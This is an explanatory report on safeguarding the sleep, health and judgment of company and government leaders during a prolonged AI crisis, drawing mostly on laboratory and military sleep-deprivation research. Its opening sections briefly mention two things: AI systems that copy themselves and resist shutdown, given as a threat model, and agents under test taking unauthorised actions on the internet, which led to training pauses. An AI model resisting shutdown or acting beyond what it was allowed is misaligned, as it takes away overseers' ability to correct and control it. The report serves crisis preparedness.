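# Protecting the judgment and health of key decision-makers in a prolonged AI crisis

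## The people who would decide in an AI crisis, and the case for protecting their judgment

An AI crisis is an emergency in which an advanced AI system contributes to a serious threat to public safety or national security, and people must make grave decisions quickly with incomplete information. It could last for months. The company leaders, safety and security staff, board members and officials handling it would face lost sleep, fear, too many reports to absorb and choices between bad outcomes. Protecting their judgment and health means arranging in advance for them to keep making good decisions, and for someone else to take over when they can't. The evidence comes mostly from sleep research, military psychology and the study of crises in government and finance, and almost none of it comes from AI crises.

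### What counts as an AI crisis

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) uses the standard definition of a crisis in crisis management, taken from a 1989 work. Policymakers are in a crisis when they face a serious threat to the basic structures or fundamental values of a system and have to make vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. Because the definition depends on the situation decision-makers face, a crisis can exist before anyone is harmed. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists three kinds of incident involving a frontier AI system that would qualify: misuse, such as a large cyberattack or help with a biological weapon; loss of human control, as when a system copies itself and resists shutdown; and unforeseen incidents, such as a failure that spreads across connected systems.

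An intense AI crisis could run on three time-scales, the shortest of which is hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's procedure for this case. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Such an alarm can come at any hour of the night.

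Over weeks, leaders' work shifts to deciding which activities to stop, what to tell governments and the public, and when it is safe to start again. Each decision limits the options for the next.

The longest scale is crunch time, the period of months to a few years just before and during the arrival of AI that transforms the world. AI safety researchers have discussed how to prepare for it since at least 2021. In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, a risk researcher now at the evaluation organisation METR, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the default path from the automation of AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence might take 12 months. Cotra would prefer society to stretch it to ten years or more. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises the window as perhaps a year or less, although Cotra also spoke of two years and of six.

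People disagree about when this period starts. Cotra expected that AI would beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Nathan Labenz, introducing the same interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, wrote in 2026 that crunch time is "arguably here now" and noted that Cotra had since publicly admitted underestimating AI capabilities. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 in which they claimed, among other things, that their companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.

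Crunch time may therefore have no first day that everyone recognises. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses the term "creeping crisis" for a threat whose potential to disrupt society is not fully understood. In such a crisis, an organisation has no obvious moment to switch to emergency staffing, and its leaders can drift into working emergency hours without deciding to.

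### OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in the summer and early autumn of 2026. Both pauses followed the discovery that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

The first emergency began on 20 July. OpenAI halted a large class of research work with its frontier models, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company stopped training for two weeks in late July. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability on its own risk scale, and it added monitoring requirements. When it told the public about the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses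 some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's rival had also paused some of its training.

On 20 September a new incident led OpenAI to stop training again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council the same week. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents tied to its agents.

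The October restart came 73 days after the first alarm. In that time OpenAI's leaders had to make decisions on all three scales: how to answer alarms, when to resume, and how fast to build more capable models. The published accounts give dates and technical measures, but they do not describe how the people involved slept or whether fatigue affected any choice. The episode shows that a new AI emergency can begin before the last one has ended, and that leaders have to handle these emergencies on top of their other duties.

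### Who would decide, and why they are few

Key decision-makers are the people whose decisions no one else could quickly make. At an AI company they include the chief executive, who can halt a training run and accept the consequences; the safety and security leads, who have to work out what an alarm means; and the board members, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. In government they are the senior officials who can use emergency powers and the heads of the technical bodies that advise them.

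The government roles are the less settled of the two. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended making the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation the federal government's lead body on AI risks. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a humanitarian worker with five years in emergency response, asks who would declare an AI incident an international emergency, who would speak to the public, and who would keep channels open between governments. If nobody has answered such questions beforehand, the decisions will fall to whoever happens to be present at the time.

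Few people would decide in an AI crisis, partly because few have the authority. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development, and that governments lack the legal power to compel disclosure. Within an organisation, large and urgent decisions go to the top. Cotra said that staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy pass a proposal up through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval, and doubted that anyone would trust a junior employee with a billion-dollar decision. The organisation would need a different process for a decision that large, and Cotra did not know what it would be.

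Secrecy further limits the number of people who could make these decisions. Chatham House observes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold what their systems can do and security reasons to hide their vulnerabilities. A capable colleague who has not seen the confidential material cannot step in at short notice. Expertise is also scarce. Regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies and rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Even within a company, perhaps only a handful of people can read a particular model's records well enough to say what it did.

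Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should decide, before an AI system reaches a danger threshold, who will respond, what powers they will hold, and what resources and specialist knowledge they can draw on. Their pilot rated government capabilities, such as the ability to contain a deployed model, against a library of crisis scenarios. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were necessary and had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would defeat the whole response. The researchers treat these results as tentative because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. They rated institutions, not individuals, but where a capability depends on one official or engineer, that person's exhaustion creates the same kind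 of gap.

### Judgment and wellbeing

Judgment is the ability to see what matters in an unclear situation, weigh options, update on new evidence and decide in time. A careful answer that arrives after the deadline is still a failure of judgment. Wiblin imagined himself in charge of billions of dollars as an intelligence explosion began, and expected to dither for a long time for fear of acting too early and looking foolish.

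Judgment is easy to confuse with alertness, intelligence and mood. Alertness is being awake and quick to respond, but an alert security lead who answers a 3 a.m. page at once may still settle on the wrong explanation. Intelligence is a general capacity to reason and learn, and it changes little from month to month, whereas a person's judgment can change within days. Mood is how a person feels, and a calm, cheerful executive can be wrong about when to restart a training run. Reaction times, puzzle scores and mood questionnaires are easier to collect than measurements of judgment, but a change in one of them does not establish a change in judgment.

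Wellbeing means a person's physical and mental health and how well their life is going for them. It matters for its own sake. People who take on a dangerous public task do not give up their right to health or a family life, and their employer owes them care even if it improves no decisions. Wellbeing also matters for decisions, because ill or exhausted people may decide worse, and those who collapse or resign take with them knowledge that few others have. The two reasons mostly favour the same measures, but they can conflict. A stimulant may keep a leader working for one more night but harm their health, and sending a sick specialist home may be right for the specialist but bad for that evening's decision.

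### The argument in five premises

The case for preparing can be set out as follows.

1. In an AI crisis, a few people will make the decisions that matter most.
2. The strain on them will last for weeks or longer.
3. Strain of that kind damages the judgment those decisions need.
4. The people affected will not reliably notice the damage.
5. Preparations made in advance can reduce the damage, or limit its consequences, at an acceptable cost.

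If all five hold, AI companies and governments should make those preparations before a crisis. The first two premises are forecasts about AI. The third and fourth are claims about people that researchers have tested in other settings. None of them depends on superintelligence arriving soon, since a lesser emergency lasting two months would strain people in much the same way.

The first premise could fail late in crunch time. Cotra expects that if progress becomes extremely fast, AI systems will have to do most of the management, approval and review, because human involvement would slow everything down. Human judgment would then matter less in daily operations and more in the decisions made beforehand, above all how much authority to hand over to AI systems and when.

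A crisis might also be over within a day, which would make the second premise false. Rotas and deputies would then matter much less, though acute stress and sudden waking would still matter. OpenAI's 73 days and Cotra's 12-month path are both evidence against assuming a short crisis. The strain would also fall on an industry whose staff already report long hours and illness.

The third premise is hard to measure. Tired people clearly respond more slowly, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that they misjudge unclear situations. The fourth premise determines which remedy is needed. If exhausted leaders could tell when they had stopped thinking well, an organisation could trust them to hand over. Otherwise, a colleague has to notice for them, or a rule has to determine when they hand over.

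The strongest objections to these protections concern their practical drawbacks. A deputy who can take over must know the secrets, and each additional person who knows them is a security risk. Handovers lose information. A rested substitute may understand less than the exhausted expert, and in a race between companies, an hour of sleep can seem to give a competitor an hour's advantage. But the preparations are much easier to make early, because an organisation in the middle of a crisis will not stop to design a rota. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to handle a series of grave challenges far faster than its institutions were built to, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

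OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a small example of how early preparation can help. People who were not dealing with an alarm decided that doubt should lead to a pause, so the team on call does not have to argue for stopping. The rule still depends on that team's judgment, because a tired and overconfident team could convince itself that a real alarm was false.

### How small differences in error add up

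Suppose, for illustration, that a leadership team makes 18 major decisions in six weeks and gets each one seriously wrong with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^18. At an error rate of 5%, that chance is about 60%. If strain raises the rate to 8%, the chance rises to about 78%, and the expected number of serious errors rises from 0.9 to 1.4.

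The error rates are invented, but the arithmetic is still useful. A difference of three percentage points, which nobody would notice in a single decision, becomes large over six weeks. Even the team with the lower rate will probably make a serious mistake, so an organisation that protects its leaders' sleep still needs ways to catch and reverse errors. If a second reader caught half the strained team's errors, the effective rate would fall to 4% and the chance of at least one getting through to about 52%, which is lower than the 5% team's chance without such a check.

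The weaker assumption is that errors are independent. The same few people would make all 18 decisions, and a mistaken belief formed in the first week could affect every later one, so errors would cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering makes a team less likely to make any error at all but more likely to make several in the same direction, leaving it fewer correct decisions to rely on.

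## How sleep loss changes decisions: laboratory evidence

Researchers have kept people awake in laboratories since the 1890s to see how their performance changes. Their work bears on two premises of the argument, that strain damages judgment and that the people affected do not reliably notice. The experiments leave no doubt that sleep loss damages attention. There is less evidence on judgment, and some of it conflicts, but it suggests that people who have lost sleep have particular trouble changing course when the situation changes.

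### Why tired people perform unevenly

Two processes govern how sleepy a person is. The pressure for sleep builds with every hour awake and drains away during sleep, quickly at first and then more slowly. The body clock, a daily rhythm generated by a small region of the brain, produces a push for wakefulness that is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. Subtracting the pressure for sleep from this push gives a rough guide to how well someone can perform, as Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) explain in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*. During a normal day both rise together, so alertness stays fairly level. If the person stays awake at night, the clock's push weakens while the pressure for sleep keeps growing.

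One experiment kept 13 healthy young men awake for 88 hours. Every two hours they took a ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person responds as quickly as possible whenever a signal appears. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. Lapses were rare on the first day and became more common with each day awake, but the men always did better in the daytime than at night, even after three nights without sleep. Someone who got up at 7 a.m. and worked through the night may therefore perform better at 5 p.m. the next day than they did at 5 a.m., despite having been awake 12 hours longer, and may wrongly conclude that the worst is over.

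Sleep loss slows even a person's fastest responses and makes performance erratic. Banks and Dinges (2007), in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction*, attribute the erratic performance to "wake state instability". The brain systems that keep a person awake compete with those that start sleep, and the balance between them shifts from moment to moment. A tired person can respond normally, miss the next signal, and then respond normally again. These lapses last from half a second to well over ten seconds, and in the worst cases the person falls asleep and needs someone to rouse them. Lapses become more frequent the longer a task goes on, so a 20-minute test produces far more than twice as many as a 10-minute one. An exhausted official could seem sharp in a short conversation and still miss important points in a two-hour briefing.

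People who have to answer an alarm in the middle of the night are also impaired by sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor performance just after waking. It is worst at night and in people who are already short of sleep. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a team member woken by a page would be least capable at the start of the half-hour.

### Why attention suffers more than reasoning

Researchers have studied total sleep deprivation (no sleep for one or more nights) more than sleep restriction (too little sleep each night over days or weeks). Sleep restriction is more common in ordinary life and would probably be more common in a long crisis, but experiments on it are expensive because researchers have to supervise people around the clock for weeks.

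Lim and Dinges's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010) pools 147 sets of test results on total sleep deprivation of up to 48 hours, drawn from 70 articles with 1,533 participants. It expresses each decline in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores normally vary.

| Type of task | What the person has to do | Decline in accuracy | Decline in speed |
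|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Respond to a single kind of signal | 0.76 (lapses) | 0.73 |
| Working memory | Hold and use information for a few moments | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Complex attention | Choose between signals or hold back a response | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Short-term memory | Recall or recognise material such as word lists | 0.38 | not calculated |
| Processing speed | Repeat a practised operation quickly | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.30 |
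| Reasoning | Solve problems and logic puzzles | 0.13 (not significant) | not calculated |

If scores follow a bell curve, a decline of 0.76 moves a person from the middle of a group of 100 rested people to about 22nd from the bottom, while a decline of 0.13 moves them only to about 45th. Speed and accuracy fell by similar amounts within each type of task, so on average the participants became neither hastier nor more cautious.

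Lim and Dinges discuss three explanations for such differences, all of which could be partly true. The first is that people have to make an effort to pay attention to a dull task, whereas a puzzle is interesting enough to keep a tired person engaged. The second is that sleep loss mainly damages vigilance, and harms other abilities only as far as they depend on it. The third is that sleep loss temporarily impairs the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and self-control, and so damages complex thinking beyond the effects of sleepiness. The pooled results fit the first two better. Performance held up better on some tests of complex attention than on tests of simple attention, even though the complex tests added only a single step, such as choosing between two buttons.

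Lim and Dinges's analysis is too limited to show that exhausted leaders can still reason well. Its average for reasoning includes only 12 results, and they disagreed. Two studies found that scores on a test of logical reasoning fell by more than one standard deviation, while another, with 76 people, found no change on the same test. Many complex tests also let people work at their own pace, and a tired person can stay accurate by slowing down, which a crisis may not allow. Most importantly, the analysis gives good estimates for the components of thought but doesn't include an estimate for judgment itself. Lim and Dinges left out experiments on decision-making because the measures used in them differed too much to combine.

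### Failing to adapt when the rules change

In a crisis, people have to learn from the results of each decision, and an explanation that was right on Monday may be wrong by Thursday. Logic puzzles don't test this kind of learning, because they contain everything needed to solve them and their rules stay the same. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues' *Feedback Blunting* (2015) describes an experiment that tested it directly.

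The researchers housed 26 adults aged 22 to 40 in a laboratory for six days and nights. After two days of normal sleep, 13 of them, chosen at random, stayed awake for 62 hours while the rest slept as usual. Everyone then had two nights of recovery sleep. Before, during and after the sleepless period, all participants did a task in which they had to respond to some stimuli and hold back for others, learning which were which from feedback on each choice. Partway through the task, the researchers reversed the rule without warning, so that participants had to hold back for the stimuli that had previously required a response, and vice versa.

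The rested group learned the first rule and adapted to the second. The sleepless group struggled to learn the first rule and did very badly after the reversal. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that reflects emotional arousal, also changed less when they received feedback. Whitney and colleagues call this feedback blunting. They suggest that a sleep-deprived person may notice an error without feeling that it matters, or may fail to connect the result with the choice that led to it.

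Inattention to feedback probably does not fully explain why the sleepless group failed to adapt. The group had more lapses of attention, but these could not account for the failure, and its performance on a separate working-memory task did not fall significantly. In a later experiment, researchers imitated missed information by hiding parts of a similar task from well-rested people. This did not reproduce the pattern of errors that sleep loss causes.

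*Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* (2023) proposes a broader account, in which lack of sleep interferes with forming new links between things, including between a choice and its outcome. This would explain why sleep-deprived people still reason logically fairly well but learn poorly from results. Some of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and must learn by trial and error which decks pay best in the long run. Sleep-deprived people are worse at learning this.

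This weakness could be serious if leaders had it in an AI crisis. Suppose a security lead has handled four false alarms, all caused by the same faulty sensor. The fifth alarm looks similar, but a check of the sensor finds nothing wrong. A rested lead would probably drop the old explanation, but one whose response to feedback was blunted by sleep loss could read the result, remember it and still act as though the sensor were to blame.

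The experiment was small, and few leaders would stay awake for 62 hours. Other tests of mental flexibility have given mixed results. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* (2025) reviews 17 studies, of which eight found that sleep loss made people less flexible, six found no decline and two found some improvement. The remaining study compared adolescents of different weights. The results may differ partly because different abilities are grouped under one name. Switching between two known rules on cue is easier than discovering without a cue that a rule no longer holds, and the second ability matters more in a crisis.

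### Gains, losses and risk

Sleep loss may also change how people respond to good and bad outcomes. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024) reports that deprived participants made poorer use of negative feedback when choosing between risky options. This began after only 8 hours of deprivation, before the consistent effects on attention and mood at 15 to 20 hours. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (2025) found a related change, "reward-chasing", after sleep restriction. Participants still responded to rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining feedback over a series of trials. The researchers suggest that this may be a selective form of feedback blunting.

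Sleep-deprived leaders might give one encouraging result more weight than a week of discouraging ones. But the evidence does not show that tired people become reckless or impatient in general. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (2022) reviews research on whether various kinds of deprivation make people more inclined to take a small reward now over a larger one later. It found no consistent effect, but only three of its studies concerned sleep, and none of those had more than 34 participants.

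### One short night

Few leaders would go two or three days without sleep, but many would sleep only four hours before an important meeting. The evidence on a single short night is fairly reassuring. Wüst and colleagues' *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) combined 44 studies with 1,087 participants, who slept a little over four hours on average in the restricted condition and about eight in the other. After the short night, people felt sleepier and did worse on tests of sustained attention. Munz's *Limited Association Between 1-Night Sleep Restriction and Cognitive Performance* (2024) reports an average change of 29 milliseconds in reaction time and 2.7 additional lapses. The researchers found no significant effect on tasks that tested working memory, processing speed, or the ability to choose between responses or hold one back.

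Studies of reaction time were more likely to be published if they found larger effects, so the true slowing may be smaller. But only five studies tested working memory and seven tested the ability to hold back a response, too few to rule out a moderate decline. *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention*, an experiment that allowed people three hours in bed, did find that they were worse at ignoring distractions, holding back responses and using working memory, though not at switching between tasks.

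An organisation therefore has little reason to remove a leader from a decision because of one night of four hours' sleep. The 2024 analysis did not cover several such nights in a row.

### Two weeks of short nights

Banks and Dinges reject the idea that people adapt to short nights and need only four to six hours of sleep. Several experiments from the 1970s to the 1990s seemed to support it, but they object that many of these had few participants, used insensitive tests or did not check that people kept to their schedules. They regard two later experiments, both published in 2003 and one from Dinges's own laboratory, as the best controlled.

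In that experiment, researchers randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 consecutive nights. The participants lived in the laboratory, got up at 7.30 every morning and took tests every two hours until late evening. The researchers compared their results with those of the 13 men who had stayed awake for 88 hours.

The eight-hour group had no significant increase in lapses. In the other two groups, lapses increased almost linearly and were still increasing on the fourteenth day. By then the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two. Many executives would consider six hours in bed normal, even in a quiet month.

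The standard model of sleep pressure did not predict this. In that model, sleepier people recover faster during sleep, so their performance should have levelled off within a few days. Van Dongen and Dinges discuss two alternatives: that extra hours awake do harm of their own, which accumulates, or that the brain gradually becomes more sensitive to lost sleep. The data fitted the first explanation well, with lapses increasing roughly in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. On that estimate, someone awake for 18 hours a day accumulates about 2.2 excess hours daily, or roughly 30 in two weeks. The 15.8-hour threshold is an average and varies widely between people.

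The other 2003 experiment, Belenky and colleagues' *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for a week. The three-hour group got steadily worse. The five- and seven-hour groups slowed down and then seemed to level off below their normal speed. The results of the two experiments differ on whether the harm from moderate restriction keeps growing or levels off, but in neither did people get used to short sleep and return to normal. Nobody has followed people under such strict control for the months that an AI crisis might last.

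Recovery can also be slow. After 88 hours awake, two nights with seven hours in bed brought reaction times almost back to normal. After two weeks of restricted sleep, two nights with eight hours in bed were not enough to do the same, and Belenky and colleagues' five- and seven-hour groups still performed below normal after three recovery nights. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times then recovered on some measures, but they still responded too early and failed to hold back when they should have. A full eight-hour night removed these errors. A leader who feels quick again after three hours' sleep may still be more likely than usual to act too soon.

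Practice can hide the decline. On an arithmetic test in the fourteen-day experiment, the eight-hour group improved steadily, while the four-hour group hardly changed. Without the rested group for comparison, four hours in bed could have seemed harmless. Crisis leaders would also be learning on the job, so their work in the third week might be no worse than in the first and still be well below what it would have been with enough sleep. There would be no rested version of the team to compare them with.

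### Who notices, and who suffers most

Unlike people who have gone a whole night without sleep, the participants on short nights did not feel terrible. Their sleepiness ratings rose in the first few days and then barely changed, while their lapses kept increasing. At the end of two weeks, when their performance was at its worst, they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. The four- and six-hour groups gave similar ratings even though the four-hour group performed worse.

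This is good but indirect evidence for the fourth premise, that people do not reliably notice the damage. The participants rated how sleepy they felt, not how well they thought they were doing, and a person who felt fine could still see from their mistakes that something was wrong. Feedback blunting makes that less likely because it weakens the response to mistakes. A rule that relies on leaders to report their own fatigue would probably work better after one sleepless night than after a month of too little sleep.

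Sleep loss also harms some people much more than others. To test whether these differences last, researchers kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. Participants spent 12 hours a night in bed for a week before two of the sessions, so that they didn't start out tired, and only six hours a night for a week before the other. The people who did badly the first time did badly again, and Van Dongen and Dinges report that consistent differences between individuals explained about two-thirds of the variation in lapses in attention. The week of shorter nights affected performance much less than these individual differences did.

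Resistant people are hard to identify in advance. Age, sex, usual sleep and many personality questionnaires did not predict how badly sleep loss would affect someone, and rested performance explained less than a quarter of the differences in lapses. Results also clustered into three largely separate groups: how tired people felt, how well they processed information and how well they stayed alert. So someone can feel fresh but lapse often, or stay alert while their thinking deteriorates.

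This limits what a quick test can show. Lim and Dinges recommend measuring sustained attention to decide whether people are fit for work, since it declines early and sharply. That makes sense for drivers and others who watch for rare signals. If a chief executive is deciding whether to resume training a model, a bad score would be a good reason for concern, but passing would not establish that their judgment was intact. A leader's reputation for coping well without sleep is even weaker evidence, because it probably rests on how they seem and feel.

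### Which parts of judgment the tasks measure

The experiments test some parts of judgment better than others. Vigilance tests measure whether a person is responsive at a given moment, which is necessary for a timely decision but is a poor guide to its quality. Gambling tasks measure how people weigh gains and losses, usually with small stakes and known rules. Reversal tasks come closest to measuring how people update on new evidence, and they provide the best evidence that sleep loss harms judgment. But their feedback is immediate and clear, whereas evidence that restarting a training run was wrong might arrive weeks later and have several possible explanations. A tired person might find such evidence even harder to connect with the original choice, but these experiments did not test that.

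None of these tasks measures how well people identify what matters, because the experimenter has already decided what they should look at. In a crisis, much of the work is deciding which reports deserve attention and what to ask about them.

The participants also differed from the people who would make decisions in an AI crisis. Most were healthy adults in their twenties and thirties who worked alone on unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. Senior leaders are usually older, know their field and have colleagues who can correct them. Experience could protect them, since well-practised skills hold up better under fatigue, or it could make them cling to a familiar explanation that no longer fits. Experiments with military officers are closer to these conditions because they involve trained people doing something like their real jobs.

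## Sleep loss among military officers and command teams

Armies have run experiments on sleep loss since at least the late 1960s. By the 1980s, night-vision equipment and faster vehicles had made it possible to keep fighting for longer than a person can stay effective. Headquarters staff seemed especially vulnerable because their work is complex and continuous, and several people have to share it. The same would be true of leaders in a long AI crisis. However, the experiments mostly tested students, young soldiers and cadets rather than senior commanders.

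### A simulated command post

Most early experiments tested people for a few minutes every hour or two, or only once a day. A tired person can make a special effort for a short test, so these experiments may have underestimated the harm from sleep loss. Angus and Heslegrave (1985) tried to avoid this problem in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance* by keeping people busy almost all the time.

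Twelve female university students aged 19 to 24 each worked alone as a duty officer in a simulated conflict. For 54 hours without sleep, they read messages about the fighting, answered questions, moved pins on a map and filed summaries for later use. The researchers mixed cognitive tests in with the messages and allowed breaks of only 5 to 20 minutes.

Performance fell by about 30% during the first night and about 60% during the second. The students made few extra errors on most tests but got much less done. On a test of logical reasoning, correct answers fell to 57% of the starting level after one night and 26% after two. So the small decline in reasoning accuracy that Lim and Dinges found could hide a large loss of output.

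From about 18 hours into the experiment, the students felt less tired just after a break than in the middle of a work session. An exhausted leader who judges their own fitness during a break may therefore be too optimistic. By the second night, the breaks hardly helped.

The declines were larger than in earlier, less demanding experiments, but those experiments used different people and different versions of the tests. The main weakness is that the students were new to the job and had no colleagues. They also processed information without commanding anything, so the experiment shows how sleep loss slows the work decisions depend on, but not how it affects the decisions themselves.

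### What tired artillery teams stopped doing

A fire direction centre is a small team that turns requests for artillery fire into aiming instructions for gun crews who cannot see their targets. *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, describes how US military researchers put four of these teams through a simulated battle in a laboratory in 1977. Each team had five soldiers, aged 18 to 24, doing their normal job. The script presented a similar mix of demands every six hours, and the teams had orders not to sleep in shifts.

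The researchers told two teams that the exercise could last 86 hours. One gave up after 45 hours and the other after 48, and by then both had made errors that would have endangered friendly troops. The other two teams did two 38-hour sessions with 34 hours of rest between them. Both finished, one of them a man short.

All four teams generally stayed accurate to the end when they handled requests for immediate fire, although three became more than 35% slower at follow-up corrections. They had more trouble with advance preparation. Each team also received lists of targets it might have to fire on later, and had to prepare the aiming data when it found time. The table shows the percentage of this preparation that the teams did not complete in their first 36 hours.

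| Task | Team 1 (up to 86 hours) | Team 4 (up to 86 hours) | Team 2 (two 38-hour sessions) | Team 3 (two 38-hour sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare data for new targets | 4 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Tell the guns which targets have priority | 8 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Revise data after the guns move | 4 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Update data for new weather | 100 | 86 | 12 | 36 |
| All preparation | 21 | 30 | 4 | 12 |

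This neglect mattered only when someone called for fire on a target the team should already have prepared. During busy periods late in the exercise, Team 1 typically took more than 300 seconds to respond, although artillery doctrine required a response in less than 20.

All four teams neglected the weather update most. It was one person's job, and nobody asked for it or commented if it was missing. Skipping it caused only small errors in aim, so a busy team might reasonably have dropped it. Failing to announce priority targets is harder to explain as a sensible choice. The guns usually had the data already and the sergeant only needed to call out a number, yet three of the four sergeants increasingly failed to do so. The researchers suspect that the sergeants were so absorbed in catching up that they missed or forgot the radio message.

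The radio operator in Team 4, the least experienced team, showed the same pattern in one person. He almost always decoded new targets, which his teammates were waiting for. But the share of reports on friendly units' locations that he left undecoded rose from about 30% to 80%, and nobody was waiting for those reports.

Belenky, Penetar and colleagues report in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* that the teams stopped updating their situation maps after about 24 hours. Early in the exercise, a team asked to fire on a hospital would check the map and question the request. Later, without a current map, it would fire without hesitation. They do not say how often this happened, and their account makes the decline sound more uniform than it was, since Teams 2 and 3 got through their first session without serious deterioration. But it does show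 how a team can follow its procedure correctly and still do something terrible because it has neglected a routine chore. An AI company's security team could make a similar mistake if it approved a restart using an outdated record of which systems a model can reach.

Belenky also debriefed soldiers after a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. After more than 48 hours with only brief, broken sleep, American crews destroyed two armoured vehicles from their own platoon during a night battle, though the men inside escaped unhurt. The crews who fired aimed accurately but had lost track of which direction was forward. Rested crews can also become confused in the dark, so the incident illustrates the risk of sleep loss but doesn't prove that sleep loss caused the mistake.

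The main weakness of the artillery study is that it had only four teams, which differed in skill. The two that expected 86 hours deteriorated sooner than the others, and the researchers suspect that the prospect of such a long and uncertain ordeal was partly responsible. If so, a crisis with no known end could be harder on people than their hours of sleep would suggest. But these two teams had also mastered the task less well at the start, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

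### Whether teammates make up for each other's fatigue

In the artillery teams, two soldiers plotted each target on separate charts and compared the results to catch errors. In Team 4, the probability that one of them would plot a target inaccurately rose from 8% to 36%. When the charts disagreed, the sergeant had to wait while the two plotters and their officer resolved the difference, which delayed the team's work. The check also could not help with targets that nobody had plotted. The sergeant mostly processed only the targets that the slower plotter had finished, so one tired plotter delayed the whole team.

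The researchers also analysed what three of the teams said during two quiet 12-minute periods in every six hours. *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, reports that total conversation eventually fell to about half its peak. Teams 1 and 4 began using the quiet periods to catch up on work well before their backlogs grew. As the backlogs mounted, they talked less about the task and drifted to other subjects. Team 2, which was better at preparing targets, used the time to rest and chat. A team that has stopped taking breaks may therefore be close to its limit even if it is still meeting every deadline.

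Compensation also depends on people noticing that something is wrong and being willing to help. *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity* (Lutton, 2026) describes an experiment in which cooperation fell after 21 hours or more without sleep. Team members put their own success ahead of the team's and overestimated how well the team was working. By 36 hours, productivity had fallen sharply. So people who are unaware of their own impairment may not notice their team's either. The experiment used a purpose-built laboratory task, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real command team.

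Teams can therefore compensate for tired members for a while, then begin to share their failures. A rested colleague would probably be a better check than another exhausted one, but neither experiment tested this by putting a rested person into a tired team.

### Foreseeing problems before an operation

The artillery study suggests that tired people neglect preparation, but its teams were also very busy. In *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013) tested 62 first-year officer cadets (average age about 24) at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy, giving them time to prepare and asking them what might go wrong. Each cadet took part in two simulated naval operations, one when rested and one after five days with an average of 2.5 hours of sleep a day. Half did the rested exercise first.

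After a briefing and 20 minutes of planning, the cadets had 10 minutes to list every tactical and moral problem that could arise. Typical problems were how to approach the target without being seen (tactical) and how to avoid civilian casualties (moral). Three experts who did not know which cadets were short of sleep rated how likely and how serious each problem was.

Rested cadets listed an average of 4.7 tactical problems and 3.0 moral ones. When short of sleep, they listed 3.5 and 2.0, about a quarter and a third fewer. The average quality of the listed problems also fell slightly, but this could have been due to chance. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made recalling the most obvious problems almost automatic, so the cadets could still do it when tired.

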